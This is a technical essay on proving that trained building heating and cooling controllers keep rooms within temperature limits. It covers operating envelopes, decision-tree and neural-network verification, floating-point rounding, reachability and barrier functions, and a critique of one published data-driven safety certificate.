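Here e is the pressure of the water vapour in the air, in hectopascals. Air at 26 °C and 45 per cent humidity scores 29, the upper end of "little discomfort". Air at 28 °C and 80 per cent scores about 39. A cooling coil dries the air only if it is colder than the air's dew point, the temperature at which moisture condenses. A policy could therefore save energy by running the coil warmer, keeping the room at exactly 28 °C but leaving it far more humid. An upper limit on dew point would prevent this.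 In winter, a policy can hold 18 °C using little energy by shutting out fresh air, which lets moisture build up and encourages mould, so the minimum temperature needs to be paired with a minimum ventilation rate.

Legal wording can also mislead. Los Angeles County requires rental units to "be able to maintain" 82 °F (27.8 °C) in all habitable rooms, although small landlords need to do this in only one room until 2032. The county's Department of Public Health says enforcement starts in January 2027. Because the ordinance requires a capability, proof that a cooling unit is large enough might satisfy it even if the software never turned the unit on. An operator who copied this wording into a controller's specification would be setting a requirement for the equipment but not for the policy.

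The air conditioning rule in Dallas, Texas, mixes the safe set with the operating envelope. *Residential indoor temperatures and health* reports that air conditioning there must maintain either 85 °F (29.4 °C) or 20 °F (11 °C) below the outdoor temperature, whichever is warmer. At 110 °F (43.3 °C) outdoors, the permitted indoor temperature is therefore 90 °F (32.2 °C). This makes sense for sizing equipment, but hotter weather does not make people more tolerant of indoor heat. It is better to keep the health limit fixed and state separately when the cooling system can no longer meet it.

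### Who chooses the envelope, and from which records

The operator should propose the envelope, because it knows the building, the people in it and the state of the equipment. The supplier should not choose the envelope alone, because a narrow one is easier to certify. Where occupants cannot easily leave, as in hospitals and care homes, a health authority or regulator should also agree to it. The supplier can then state how much of the envelope its certificate covers. If the site can reach 43 °C and the certificate covers only up to 38 °C, the operator has to handle the remaining five degrees by other means, such as more cooling equipment or a plan to move people.

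Designers often take the weather from typical-year files, because building simulations commonly run on them. Such a file joins twelve real months from different years, each chosen because it was close to the long-term pattern. These files are sensible for estimating annual energy use but wrong for setting an operating envelope, because the selection tends to discard months with extreme weather.

An and colleagues tested their policies only on January data from typical-year weather files for Pittsburgh and Tucson. To estimate how many samples they needed, they assumed that outdoor temperatures generally range from 0 to 36 °C. Pittsburgh is routinely colder than that in January, and Tucson is regularly hotter in summer. Their results may well hold for the month they simulated, but they don't show how the policies would perform in a heat wave.

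Historical extremes are a better starting point. The California Department of Housing and Community Development lists the 99th-percentile outdoor temperature for each month from May to October in the state's 16 climate zones. In five of these climate zones, the figure for at least one month exceeds the 38.4 °C that the example zone can withstand. Palm Springs has a figure of 117 °F (47.2 °C) in June. Riverside's highest figure, 101 °F (38.3 °C), is just below the limit. However, a 99th percentile excludes the hottest 1 per cent of hours, about seven a month, and the operator needs the guarantee for those hours.

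The envelope should state the warmest night and the longest hot spell as well as a peak temperature, because indoor temperatures can climb over several hot days if the building cannot lose its heat at night. How long past weather affects the indoor temperature depends on the ratio C / U, which is eight hours in the example. After a day at full cooling, only about 5 per cent of any difference in starting temperature remains. A heavy masonry building responds more slowly, so its envelope needs a weather sequence of several days.

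Future heat can also exceed anything on record. The 2021 heat wave in British Columbia far exceeded the province's earlier temperature records, and at least 619 people died. Health Canada reports that 98 per cent of the deaths from heat occurred indoors. The operator should therefore add a margin above the hottest weather on record, and climate projections can help set its size. For new homes, the California department recommends evaluating modelled future weather because it would represent a building's lifetime better than historical data. It cites an estimate that heat waves in the state's Central Valley could last two weeks longer by 2050.

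A cooling unit may still be running in the 2040s, so whoever sizes it should use climate projections that extend that far. A control policy is much easier to replace, so its envelope of assumed conditions needs to cover only the years until the next approval, provided the certificate has an expiry date and somebody updates the weather data before renewing it. The renewal review should also compare the assumed heat gains with the building's actual occupancy, and the assumed cooling capacity with recent measurements of the unit.

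## Checking what the trained controller will command

Whether a room stays within its temperature limit depends on both the policy and the building, but some faults can be found in the policy alone. If a room is at 29 °C and the policy asks for 31 °C, an assessor can see that the command is wrong without a model of the building. The policy is a fixed function once training ends, so an assessor can try to prove, before installation, that a statement about its commands holds for every possible input. The difficulty of the proof depends mainly on the form of the function.

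### Turning a policy into a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of yes/no questions, such as whether the zone is warmer than 24 °C. Each series of answers leads to a leaf, which holds a command. Trees are easy to check but hard to train, so in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) trained a neural network first and then fitted a tree to its decisions. Their algorithm, VIPER, records what the network does in many states and gives more weight to those where a wrong action would most reduce future reward. On small problems, the trees performed as well as the networks. The team proved that one tree never loses a toy version of the video game Pong, and that another is stable when it balances a pole on a moving cart.

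An and colleagues used the same idea for heating and cooling, but started from a planner instead of a trained network. At each step, the planner uses a thermal model learned from building data to compare 1,000 random sequences of setpoints and picks the best. Because the search is random, the same weather can produce different commands. In ten runs of one simulated day, an earlier planner of this kind chose both its lowest and highest heating setpoints, 15 °C and 22 °C, at the same time step, each with a probability of more than 10 per cent. Such a planner is hard to approve because a test shows only what it did on that occasion.

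For each input, the team therefore ran the planner many times and kept the most common setpoint. They then fitted a tree to the results. The inputs were the zone temperature, four weather measurements and the number of people in the zone, all drawn from recorded data with a little random noise added. About 100 examples were enough for good control, and generating them took 28 minutes. In a simulated January in Pittsburgh, the tree saved 149.6 kWh compared with the building's default controller, while a leading earlier learned controller saved 129.6 kWh.

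Extracting the tree did not reduce performance here. But a proof about the tree applies to the installed controller only if the supplier installs the tree itself, rather than the original planner or network.

### Checking every leaf

An and colleagues use the tree to prove their rule that setpoints must be below the zone temperature in zones that are too warm and above it in zones that are too cold. Their algorithm goes through the tree leaf by leaf:

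1. Trace the path from the top of the tree to the leaf.
2. Start with all possible inputs and keep only those that give the right answer to every question on the path. What remains is a box, meaning a range for each input.
3. If the box contains only zones that are too warm or too cold, compare the leaf's setpoint with the zone temperatures in the box.
4. If the setpoint breaks the rule, replace it with the middle of the comfort range.

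Suppose the comfort range is 20 to 23.5 °C, and a leaf handles zones warmer than 24 °C when it is at most 5 °C outdoors and more than three people are inside. If the leaf commands 25 °C, a zone at 24.5 °C receives a setpoint above its own temperature. The repair changes the command to 21.75 °C, which is below every zone temperature in the box. This check needs no sampling because the box includes every combination of inputs that can reach the leaf, even weather that never occurred in the training data.

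The Pittsburgh tree had 599 leaves, and none needed repair. The Tucson tree had 1,646, and the team repaired 88 of them, about 5 per cent. All 88 were for zones that were too cold, so without the check the controller could have given a cold room a setpoint no higher than its current temperature. An assessor can also check the leaf count, because a single unchecked leaf is enough to break a guarantee. If every question has two answers, a tree has one more leaf than it has questions, so Pittsburgh's total of 1,199 questions and leaves implies 600 leaves instead of 599. This may be a misprint.

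The algorithm, at least as An and colleagues printed it, can also miss unsafe leaves because it examines a leaf only if the whole box lies outside the comfort range. For example, it skips a leaf for zones between 23 and 25 °C because that box crosses the upper limit. If the leaf commands 24 °C, a zone that is already too warm at 23.8 °C gets a setpoint above its own temperature. This could be one reason why no leaf failed for zones that were too warm. The team simulated only January, and if the data contained few overheated zones, the tree may have few leaves that deal only with them. Splitting each box that crosses a comfort limit and checking the part outside would fix the problem.

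Each zone also has separate setpoints for heating and cooling, and the rule doesn't specify which one it applies to. In a room at 28 °C, a heating setpoint of 20 °C is below the room temperature but doesn't switch on the cooling. The check should therefore test the cooling setpoint in warm rooms and the heating setpoint in cold ones.

With these corrections, the check would prove that the setpoint always points in the right direction, but nothing about the room temperature. A zone at 27 °C with a setpoint of 26.9 °C satisfies the rule, although the control loop may barely open the cooling valve. The example zone with 6 kW of cooling would still overheat when the outdoor temperature is above 38.4 °C, whatever the setpoint. A claim about temperatures needs a closed-loop proof, which includes the plant.

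### From one step to many

For zones already within the comfort range, An and colleagues only estimate the probability of staying there for one more step. They draw random inputs and use the thermal model to predict the next temperature. The estimate was 95.1 per cent for Tucson and 94.6 per cent for Pittsburgh. Both figures describe the thermal model, and the real building could behave differently.

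If failures were independent, a 95 per cent chance of staying safe at each step would mean a 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent, chance over the four steps in an hour. An and colleagues claim that checking one step is equivalent to checking any number of steps. They argue that if a zone fails later, the one-step check counts the state just before the failure as unsafe, so the number of unsafe states stays the same. But many starting states can lead to that one unsafe state, and all of them eventually fail.

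If 20 equally likely states form a chain in which each leads to the next and the last leads out of the comfort range, only one fails at the next step, so the one-step figure is 95 per cent. The last four states fail within four steps, which lowers the figure to 80 per cent, and all 20 fail within 20 steps, or five hours. If the other 19 states each led back to themselves instead, the figure would stay at 95 per cent however long the zone ran. A one-step figure of 95 per cent is therefore compatible with anything from 0 to 95 per cent over five hours. To estimate the probability for a day, the team would have to simulate whole days, the slower method it wanted to avoid.

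### Bounding the output of a neural network

Many policies are neural networks, and a tree that imitates one closely may need a huge number of leaves. Programs called verifiers work on the network directly. Most of them are designed for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, x): the input x if it is positive, and zero otherwise. A tiny policy with one input, the room temperature T, and two such units shows how they work:

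h₁ = max(0, T − 25)

h₂ = max(0, T − 27)

setpoint = 24 − 0.5 · h₁ + 0.4 · h₂

The claim to prove is that the setpoint is at most 24 °C for every room temperature from 26 to 30 °C. A controller that does this would also satisfy An and colleagues' rule for warm zones, because every room in this range is warmer than 24 °C.

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which carries the range of the input through the network. As T goes from 26 to 30, h₁ goes from 1 to 5 and h₂ from 0 to 3. The resulting upper bound on the setpoint combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, which gives 24 − 0.5 + 1.2 = 24.7. The proof fails, although the claim is true, because these two values never occur together. The network gives h₁ = 1 only at 26 °C and h₂ = 3 only at 30 °C.

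Splitting the range reduces this error:

| Room temperature (°C) | h₁ | h₂ | Upper bound on setpoint (°C) | At most 24? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 to 30 | 1 to 5 | 0 to 3 | 24.7 | Not proved |
| 26 to 27 | 1 to 2 | 0 | 23.5 | Proved |
| 27 to 30 | 2 to 5 | 0 to 3 | 24.2 | Not proved |
| 27 to 28.5 | 2 to 3.5 | 0 to 1.5 | 23.6 | Proved |
| 28.5 to 30 | 3.5 to 5 | 1.5 to 3 | 23.45 | Proved |

Splitting at 27 °C is not enough, but a second split at 28.5 °C completes the proof. The computation needed grows quickly with the number of inputs. The controller of An and colleagues has six inputs, so cutting each range into 32 parts would produce 32⁶ boxes, about a billion.

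Better verifiers keep track of how each unit depends on the input. Between 26 and 30 °C, h₁ is exactly T − 25. The graph of h₂ bends at 27 °C, but it never rises above the straight line from 0 at 26 °C to 3 at 30 °C, which is 0.75 · (T − 26). Putting both into the formula gives

setpoint ≤ 24 − 0.5 · (T − 25) + 0.4 · 0.75 · (T − 26) = 28.7 − 0.2 · T

The right-hand side is largest at 26 °C, where it equals 23.5. This proves the claim without any splitting.

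Another method uses the Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how much the output can change per unit change of the input. In this range, the setpoint changes by at most 0.5 °C per degree of room temperature. The setpoint is 22.9 °C when the room is at 28 °C, and no temperature in the range is more than two degrees away, so the setpoint cannot exceed 22.9 + 2 · 0.5 = 23.9 °C. Likewise, a thermometer error of 0.5 °C changes the setpoint by at most 0.25 °C. For a large network, the smallest valid constant is hard to find, so tools use a larger one that is easier to calculate. Here, adding the sizes of the two weights gives 0.9, which raises the bound to 24.7 °C, and the proof fails again.

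Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier sound if every claim it confirms is true, and complete if it confirms every true claim. Methods that only calculate bounds can be sound but are not complete, as the failed proofs above illustrate. A complete solver treats the bend in each unit as two separate cases. In the example, it searches for a room temperature with a setpoint above 24 °C:

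- If T is at most 27, h₂ is zero, and the setpoint exceeds 24 °C only if T is below 25.
- If T is above 27, the setpoint is 25.7 − 0.1 · T, which exceeds 24 only if T is below 17.

Both cases contradict the assumed range, so no such temperature exists. If the claim were false, the solver would find a counterexample. With a limit of 23.4 °C, for example, it could return a room temperature of 26 °C, at which the controller commands a setpoint of 23.5 °C. Many current tools combine the two approaches by calculating bounds first and splitting the problem into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

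A proof can also succeed even when the policy has an obvious fault. If the weight 0.4 were 0.6, the setpoint would still stay below 24 °C, but once the room was above 27 °C, the setpoint would rise as the room got hotter. To rule this out, an assessor has to compare the network's outputs for two different room temperatures. The standard format for writing claims for verifiers could not express such comparisons until a new version came out in 2026.

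### What verifiers can handle

A network with 300 ReLUs can have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases. Szász and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Katz and colleagues that complete verification is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that is always fast for NP-complete problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a report by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), includes a set of test networks that illustrates why verification can be slow. Each network encodes a logic puzzle with up to 100 yes/no variables. The inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, but part of the network rejects everything except 0 and 1. A single ReLU can help to do this, because x − 2 · max(0, x − 0.5) is zero only at the two ends of that range. Verifying such a network means solving the puzzle, and 100 variables have 2¹⁰⁰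 combinations. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly.

Real tasks are often much easier than the worst case, and four tools solved all 100 of these puzzles. The competition gives every tool the same tasks, each with a network, a claim and a time limit, on cloud computers of equal cost. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track tasks, or 94 per cent.

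The best comparison for a building controller is probably ACAS Xu, a group of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs. Three tools solved all 186 verification tasks within the limit of 116 seconds per task, proving 139 claims and finding counterexamples to the other 47. When researchers first tried these tasks, some took days and others never finished. Verifying a policy of similar size is therefore realistic today, provided the claim is only about the commands it gives.

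A network's number of parameters (the weights and other constants set by training) is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 tasks for an image network with 138 million parameters, but only 38 of 60 tasks for a group of image networks that included many known hard cases. A wider input range also makes verification harder, because more units could be on either side of their bend. Many image tasks cover only tiny changes to one picture, whereas a claim about a controller should cover its whole operating envelope.

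Verifiers can also give wrong answers. Ladner and colleagues list one incorrect result for the winner and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, although these counts include violations reported without a valid counterexample. The competition can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof usually comes to light only if another tool finds a counterexample. On one group of 200 tasks, ACT reported a proof for every task, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may have been better at these tasks, but the group was unlikely to expose false proofs because its creators had removed most cases with counterexamples.

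Some tools do not attempt a proof. SobolBox can return "holds" after searching for violations and finding none, and its developer describes these results as unsound. An operator should therefore ask which tool and settings the supplier used, and have a second, independent tool repeat the check. Ladner and colleagues say that requiring every tool to produce a proof of its positive answers is a long-term goal, so operators cannot yet expect such proofs as standard.

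### From exact numbers to the installed computer

Most verifiers prove claims about a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but the installed controller uses floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits. For example, Szász and colleagues note that 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0 in single precision (32 bits per number) but as 1 in double precision (64 bits). The order of additions can also change the result, and parallel hardware may use a different order in each run. A verifier that is sound for the exact network may therefore be wrong about the installed one.

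Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how much this matters for networks that label images. Each certificate is a claim that every image within a given distance of the original gets the same label. For three normally trained networks in single precision, Murray found false certificates only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter in practice. With 16-bit numbers, the distances grew to between about 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³. An operator should take this into account if the controller runs on a small device with low-precision arithmetic.

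Murray also altered one network by adding a million to each value in a hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic, the two changes almost cancel. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at the standard distance. At least 24 of those certificates were false, because rounding errors in the huge intermediate numbers swamped the small differences that decide the label. A certifier that assumes exact arithmetic cannot detect this problem. Murray's own certifier accounts for rounding error with an upper bound, and it rejected every certificate that the search had disproved. However, it covers only ReLU networks, and its theory excludes smooth functions such as the hyperbolic tangent, which many control policies use.

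Checking the program code itself would avoid the gap between the exact network and the installed one, but the tools for this are much weaker. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares eight general software verifiers on 912 tasks. CBMC, in its basic configuration, gave the most correct answers, with 371 right and 121 wrong. ESBMC made no mistakes but solved only 162.

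A decision tree largely avoids the problem because it compares numbers without adding or multiplying them. For a neural network, the practical remedy is to leave a margin. The example policy never exceeds 23.5 °C, which is half a degree below its limit, and normal rounding errors in a network of that size are thousands of times smaller than that. The software around the network can also push a command over the limit. The thermostat in the Indiana house accepted only half degrees, so a network output of 23.8 °C would reach it as 24 °C. If the limit were 23.9 °C, a correct proof about the network would still allow a command above it. The supplier should therefore state the claim for the command that reaches the equipment, after all rounding, clipping and unit conversion.

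## Proving that the building stays within its limits

A closed-loop proof has to establish forward invariance, which means that a building that starts in the safe set stays there for every disturbance in the operating envelope. Checking a single time step from every safe state is enough. If each one leads to another safe state, whatever the weather and the occupants do within the envelope, then every later step also starts from a safe state.

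### One room, one time step

Suppose the example zone has a policy that gives no cooling up to 26 °C and 4 kW for each degree above that, until the unit reaches its capacity:

Q = min(capacity, 4 · max(0, T − 26))

The policy decides every 15 minutes. Over that time, the heat balance is approximately

T_next = T + 0.125 · (0.25 · (T_out − T) + G − Q)

where 0.125 is a quarter of an hour divided by the heat capacity of 2 kWh/K. The worst conditions in the envelope are 38 °C outdoors and 3 kW of internal gains, when the unit can remove 5.66 kW. A room at 28 °C then gains 5.5 kW and loses 5.66 kW, so it ends the step at 27.98 °C. In this loop, a cooler start always leads to a cooler finish. No room at or below 28 °C can therefore end a step above it, which proves the claim for all time.

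The proof depends on the 15-minute interval. If the same policy set the cooling only once an hour, a room at 26 °C would get no cooling for the whole hour and would reach 28.8 °C.

It also leaves out the walls, which store heat. Suppose they pass 0.5 kW to the air for each degree they are warmer than the room. At 28 °C, the cooling unit has only 0.16 kW to spare, so walls one degree warmer than the air would push the room over its limit. The occupants would still accept any state with a room temperature of at most 28 °C, but the set of all such states is no longer invariant. The proof needs a smaller set that also limits the wall temperature, and finding that set is often the hardest part.

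### Following every possible state

One way to prove that a building stays within its limits is to compute reachable sets. A tool starts with all the states in which the building might begin, calculates a shape that contains every state the building could reach one step later, and repeats this. If no shape contains an unsafe state, the building stays within its limits up to the last step calculated. If a new shape also lies entirely within the earlier ones, the building can't reach any new states, and under suitable conditions it stays within its limits forever.

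The simplest shape is a box, with a separate range for each variable. Suppose the example room starts between 26 and 27 °C, with 38 °C outdoors and gains of 3 kW. The policy commands between 0 and 4 kW of cooling. As with interval arithmetic on a network alone, the tool combines the warmest room with the least cooling, although the two never occur together. Its upper bound is 27.75 °C after one step and 28.4 °C after two, so the proof fails. The room can actually reach at most 27.22 °C after one step and 27.32 °C after two.

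Better tools use shapes that preserve the link between temperature and command. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) combine the policy and the plant over all time steps into one large calculation and bound it as a whole. When the bounds are too loose, they split the calculation into cases. They report significant improvements over earlier tools but still describe scalability as the central obstacle.

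Decision trees are easy to check one command at a time, but proving that they keep a building within its limits can be awkward. In *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, Schilling, Lukina and colleagues pass a set of states down the tree and split it wherever the answer to a question, such as whether the zone is warmer than 24 °C, differs between states. The two parts can receive very different commands, and each may split again at the next step. They proved that even when the controlled system is very simple, the problem is undecidable without a time limit, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. With a time limit, it is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as the NP-complete problem of verifying a neural network alone.

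Their method also covers the time between decisions. In one example, a drone is inside its permitted corridor at every sampled moment but leaves it briefly in between. Rooms usually warm too slowly for this to matter much, but refrigerant pressure could rise above its limit and fall back between two samples.

Reachability tools need explicit equations for the building and a range for every disturbance. Many learned building controllers are trained in EnergyPlus, a large simulation program that calculates heat flows numerically and doesn't provide such equations. Someone must therefore write a simpler model first and establish how far it can differ from the building.

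### What current tools can handle

ARCH-COMP is an annual competition in which developers run verification tools on shared problems. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, cover plants with neural controllers. Althoff, Carraro and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, cover linear plants, in which doubling every cause doubles the effect. Together, their results show which problems are hard:

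| Problem | State variables | Control steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone climbing to a set height | 12 | 50 | CORA proved it in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes; JuliaReach did not |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 20 | CROWN-Reach proved it in 67 seconds and JuliaReach in 14 minutes; CORA did not |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 500 | CORA proved it after narrowing the starting ranges to 40 per cent |
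| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | No tool proved it |
| Heat spreading through a block | 125,000 | No controller | CORA proved it in 20 minutes |
| The same block in finer detail | 1,000,000 | No controller | No tool proved it |

The neural controllers had at most 12 inputs and about a thousand neurons. The problems were the same as in 2025, and Sasaki and colleagues say that essentially the same cases were solved. They suggest that the cart is difficult because the network and the plant interact so often. A building controller that acts every ten minutes makes 144 decisions a day, more than the drone but fewer than the cart.

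The heated block has far more variables than any building model would need for its walls, but it has no controller or outside disturbance, and only its starting temperature is uncertain. Althoff and colleagues also report that CORA handled a randomly generated linear plant with 5,000 variables and five uncertain inputs in 27 seconds. Heat conduction through walls is close to linear, so a detailed wall model need not prevent a proof. The neural policy and equipment whose output changes with temperature are harder to handle.

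Training can make a policy easier to verify. For a robot that had to avoid an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a conventionally trained network and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained to tolerate small errors in its inputs. A supplier who wants a closed-loop proof should therefore plan for it before training.

An assessor should also check how the tool represents time. Three tools proved the claim for a single pendulum whose controller acts at fixed intervals. A fourth, immrax, found a violation because it modelled the controller as acting continuously. These closed loops are different, so both results may be correct.

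### Replacing the sets with one formula

A barrier function h assigns a number to every state. It must be negative in every unsafe state, and the states where it is zero or positive form the set in which the plant should stay. In discrete time, the condition is

h(x_next) ≥ (1 − α) · h(x)

for every state x with h(x) ≥ 0 and every disturbance in the envelope, with α above zero and at most one. If h starts at zero or above, it can never become negative. With α = 1, the condition only requires the next state to be in the set. A smaller α also limits how quickly the plant may approach the edge.

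For the example room without walls, h can be 28 − T. In the worst conditions, this margin shrinks fastest at 26 °C, from 2 to 1.25 °C in one step, so the condition holds with α = 0.375. With walls, h would also have to fall as the walls get warmer. Some publications, including *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026), reverse the sign, so an assessor should check which convention a certificate uses. Software can use the same condition to screen commands during operation.

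Checking a proposed h is much easier than finding one. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool called PRoTECT that searches for h among polynomials, which are sums of terms such as 3 · x² · y. It tries to rewrite each condition as a sum of squares, which cannot be negative. The plant must also be polynomial. Most neural policies are not, so a supplier would have to approximate the network with a polynomial and add the approximation error to the disturbances.

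The search grows quickly with the number of variables. The building automation problem in Abate and colleagues' competition has seven continuous variables. A polynomial of degree four has 330 coefficients for seven variables and about 2.3 million for 84. Other tools divide the state space into cells. With only ten cells per variable, seven variables produce ten million cells and 84 produce 10⁸⁴.

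PRoTECT can also handle random disturbances, but it then only bounds the probability of reaching an unsafe state. Let B be a function that is never negative, is at most b at the start and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. If its expected value rises by at most c per step, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within N steps is at most b + c · N. With b = 0.01 and c = 0.0001, the bound is 2.4 per cent for one day of ten-minute steps. After 69 days it reaches 100 per cent, so this particular B no longer gives a useful bound, though the building may still be safe.

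Kushwaha and Biron see large numbers of variables and incomplete measurements as the main barrier to scaling up these methods. Buildings have both problems, and their measurements are incomplete because they rarely have sensors inside their walls.

### Using recorded data instead of equations

Lipschitz arguments seem to allow a proof without the missing equations. Suppose the next temperature changes by at most L degrees per degree of starting temperature, and every possible starting temperature is within ε of a recorded one. Then every possible next temperature is within r = L · ε of a recorded next temperature. If all the recorded next temperatures are at least r inside the limits, no possible starting temperature can lead outside them in one step.

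For the example room in the worst conditions, L is 0.97, and a temperature of 28 °C leads to one only 0.02 °C inside the limit at the next step. The recorded temperatures must therefore be about 0.04 °C apart, which takes 200 records to cover the range from 20 to 28 °C. Eight such rooms would need records for 200⁸ combinations of temperatures, or more than 10¹⁸. The method doesn't require equations, but it does need a proven value of L, and the amount of data grows exponentially with the number of variables.

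Ziadi and colleagues used this approach for the eight-zone site in Morocco. Their state has 84 variables: the eight zone temperatures and 76 others, including the weather, humidity, occupancy and power use. Their theorem adds up four contributions to the buffer r:

| What may differ from the recorded data | Sensitivity | Radius | Contribution to r (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zone temperatures | 34.616 | 0.0107 | 0.372 |
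| The other 76 variables | 309.970 | 0.00089 | 0.277 |
| The policy's commands | 13.517 × 8.298 | 0.00296 | 0.332 |
| Disturbances | 160.282 | 0.00010 | 0.016 |
| Total | | | 0.997 |

Each radius is meant to be the greatest distance from any possible state to the nearest recorded one. In the third row, 13.517 measures how strongly commands affect temperatures, and 8.298 is the policy's Lipschitz constant.

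By the theorem, the comfort band of 20 to 26 °C is forward invariant if two conditions hold. First, r must be less than 3.0 °C, half the band's width. Second, every recorded successor must have all eight zones at least r inside the band, which means between 20.997 and 25.003 °C.

The certified margin of 2.003 °C (3.0 minus 0.997) is half the width of the narrower band, not the distance that rooms keep from their limits. A positive margin shows only that this band exists. The guarantee depends on the second condition.

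Ziadi and colleagues retrained the policy for certification, with a weight of 0.99 on comfort and 0.01 on energy. The certificate therefore doesn't apply to the policy that had a zone outside the band in 15.4 per cent of time steps, or to the one that saved 27.6 per cent of energy. Nor does the 15.4 per cent violation rate disprove the certificate. The paper's summary gives the certificate and the violation rate together without mentioning the retraining, so they appear to describe one controller. Ziadi and colleagues report no energy use for the certified policy.

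### Testing the proof

The theorem's conclusion mostly follows from its assumptions. One small gap is that the covering condition is stated only for states, while the proof needs a recorded point close in both state and disturbance. The larger problems concern whether the assumptions hold. The tests below are an independent analysis and have not been published.

Of the five sensitivities, only the policy's constant of 8.298 was calculated as an upper limit. Ziadi and colleagues estimated the others by comparing pairs of recorded states and taking the largest ratio. The largest ratio in a sample can't exceed the true maximum, so even perfect measurements would produce only a lower limit, and the proof requires an upper one. In the example room, data recorded between 26 and 27.4 °C in the worst conditions would give an estimate of 0.47. Above that range, where the room is close to its limit,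 the cooling unit is already at full power and can't respond further, so the true sensitivity is 0.97.

The pairs also differed "primarily", rather than solely, in the variable under study, so other effects could distort the ratios. The figure of 34.616 would allow a site that is one degree warmer now to be 34.6 degrees warmer ten minutes later, which is physically implausible. An overestimate would only make the proof more cautious, but this one suggests that the method didn't separate the variable's effect from others. Wall temperatures, which are not among the 84 variables, could be one cause, since two records that look almost identical may lead to different temperatures if the walls are warmer in one.

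The radii don't measure coverage either. Ziadi and colleagues set the radius to the largest distance between any recorded state and its nearest recorded neighbour, and stated that every state must lie within that distance of a recorded one. Suppose the recorded room temperatures are 22.00, 22.01, 25.00 and 25.01 °C. Each has a neighbour 0.01 °C away, so the radius would be 0.01 °C, although a room at 23.5 °C is almost 1.5 °C from any record. Repeating the same simulated day would shrink the radius further without adding new states.

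A simulated year provides 52,560 data points, far too few for true coverage. Covering every combination of eight zone temperatures between 20 and 26 °C to within 0.0107 °C would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ points, even without the other 76 variables.

Ziadi and colleagues also haven't shown that the second condition holds. Their evidence is a year of temperatures within the full band of 20 to 26 °C, but the theorem requires temperatures to stay within the narrower band. A room that reached 25.5 °C would be comfortable but would break the condition.

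More importantly, the conditions contradict each other if the data come from ordinary operation:

1. In a continuous record, each state is the successor of the one before. If all successors lie at least r inside the band, so do all recorded states, apart from the first of each run.
2. A room at exactly 26 °C is in the safe set, and its temperature differs by at least r from that of every such record.
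3. Coverage requires a record within the zone-temperature radius of that room, so this radius must be at least r.
4. The buffer r includes 34.6 times this radius, so r must be at least 34.6 · r.

No positive r can satisfy the last line. In the published figures, a room at 26 °C would be at least 0.997 °C from the data, while the stated radius is 0.0107 °C. If the radius were 0.997 °C, the first contribution alone would be 34.5 °C, but only 3.0 °C is available. The few states at the start of each run can't fix this, because they would have to cover the whole edge of the safe set. More data from normal operation wouldn't help either, because a controller that keeps rooms well inside the band never brings them to the edge.

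The certificate therefore doesn't establish forward invariance, even for the simulated site. The remaining evidence is a test in which the retrained policy kept every zone between 20 and 26 °C for one simulated year. That is a clear improvement on violations in 15.4 per cent of time steps, but the test covers only one typical weather year.

Ziadi and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They say the certificate depends on how accurate the estimated constants are and on which operating conditions the data cover. They also point out that their equipment model is idealised, that occupancy follows a fixed timetable, and that they haven't yet tested the policy in a physical building.

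### What would repair it

One way to fix this is to record the missing states in a simulator. The team could start the zones at the edges of the band, in every combination and in all kinds of weather, and record what happens next. This would remove the contradiction, because the starting states would no longer have to be successors. The second condition would still be very demanding. With a buffer of 0.997 °C, the controller would have to cool a room from 26 to 25.003 °C within ten minutes, but under the worst conditions the example zone can cool from its limit by only about 0.01 °C in that time. The buffer has to be smaller than the amount the equipment can move the temperature back from the limit in one step, so for such a zone it would have to be roughly a hundred times smaller.

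The other repair is a plant model with a proven limit on its error. A supplier could then divide the proof into two parts. Suppose a verifier proves that the policy always commands full cooling when the example zone is at 27.25 °C or above. Even with no cooling, a zone just below that temperature warms by only 0.71 °C in 15 minutes and finishes at 27.96 °C, and a zone that starts cooler finishes lower. At or above 27.25 °C, full cooling keeps the zone at or below 28 °C. The zone therefore stays within its limit whatever the policy does at lower temperatures.

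The first part is a claim about commands, which current verifiers can prove for networks of moderate size. The second part is a heat balance for each zone, so the work doesn't grow exponentially with the number of zones. If the policy sends setpoints instead of cooling power, the supplier must also show that the local control loop responds with full cooling.

The error limit is the difficult part. At 38 °C outdoors, the example has 0.16 kW of spare cooling capacity, or 0.02 °C per step. The spare capacity disappears if the model overstates the cooling capacity by 3 per cent. At 35 °C outdoors, the spare capacity is 1.25 kW, so the proof could still hold with an error of about a fifth of the unit's output. Another 1 kW of cooling capacity would increase the permitted error at 38 °C more than sevenfold. A larger cooling unit or a narrower envelope can therefore help the proof more than a better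 verifier.

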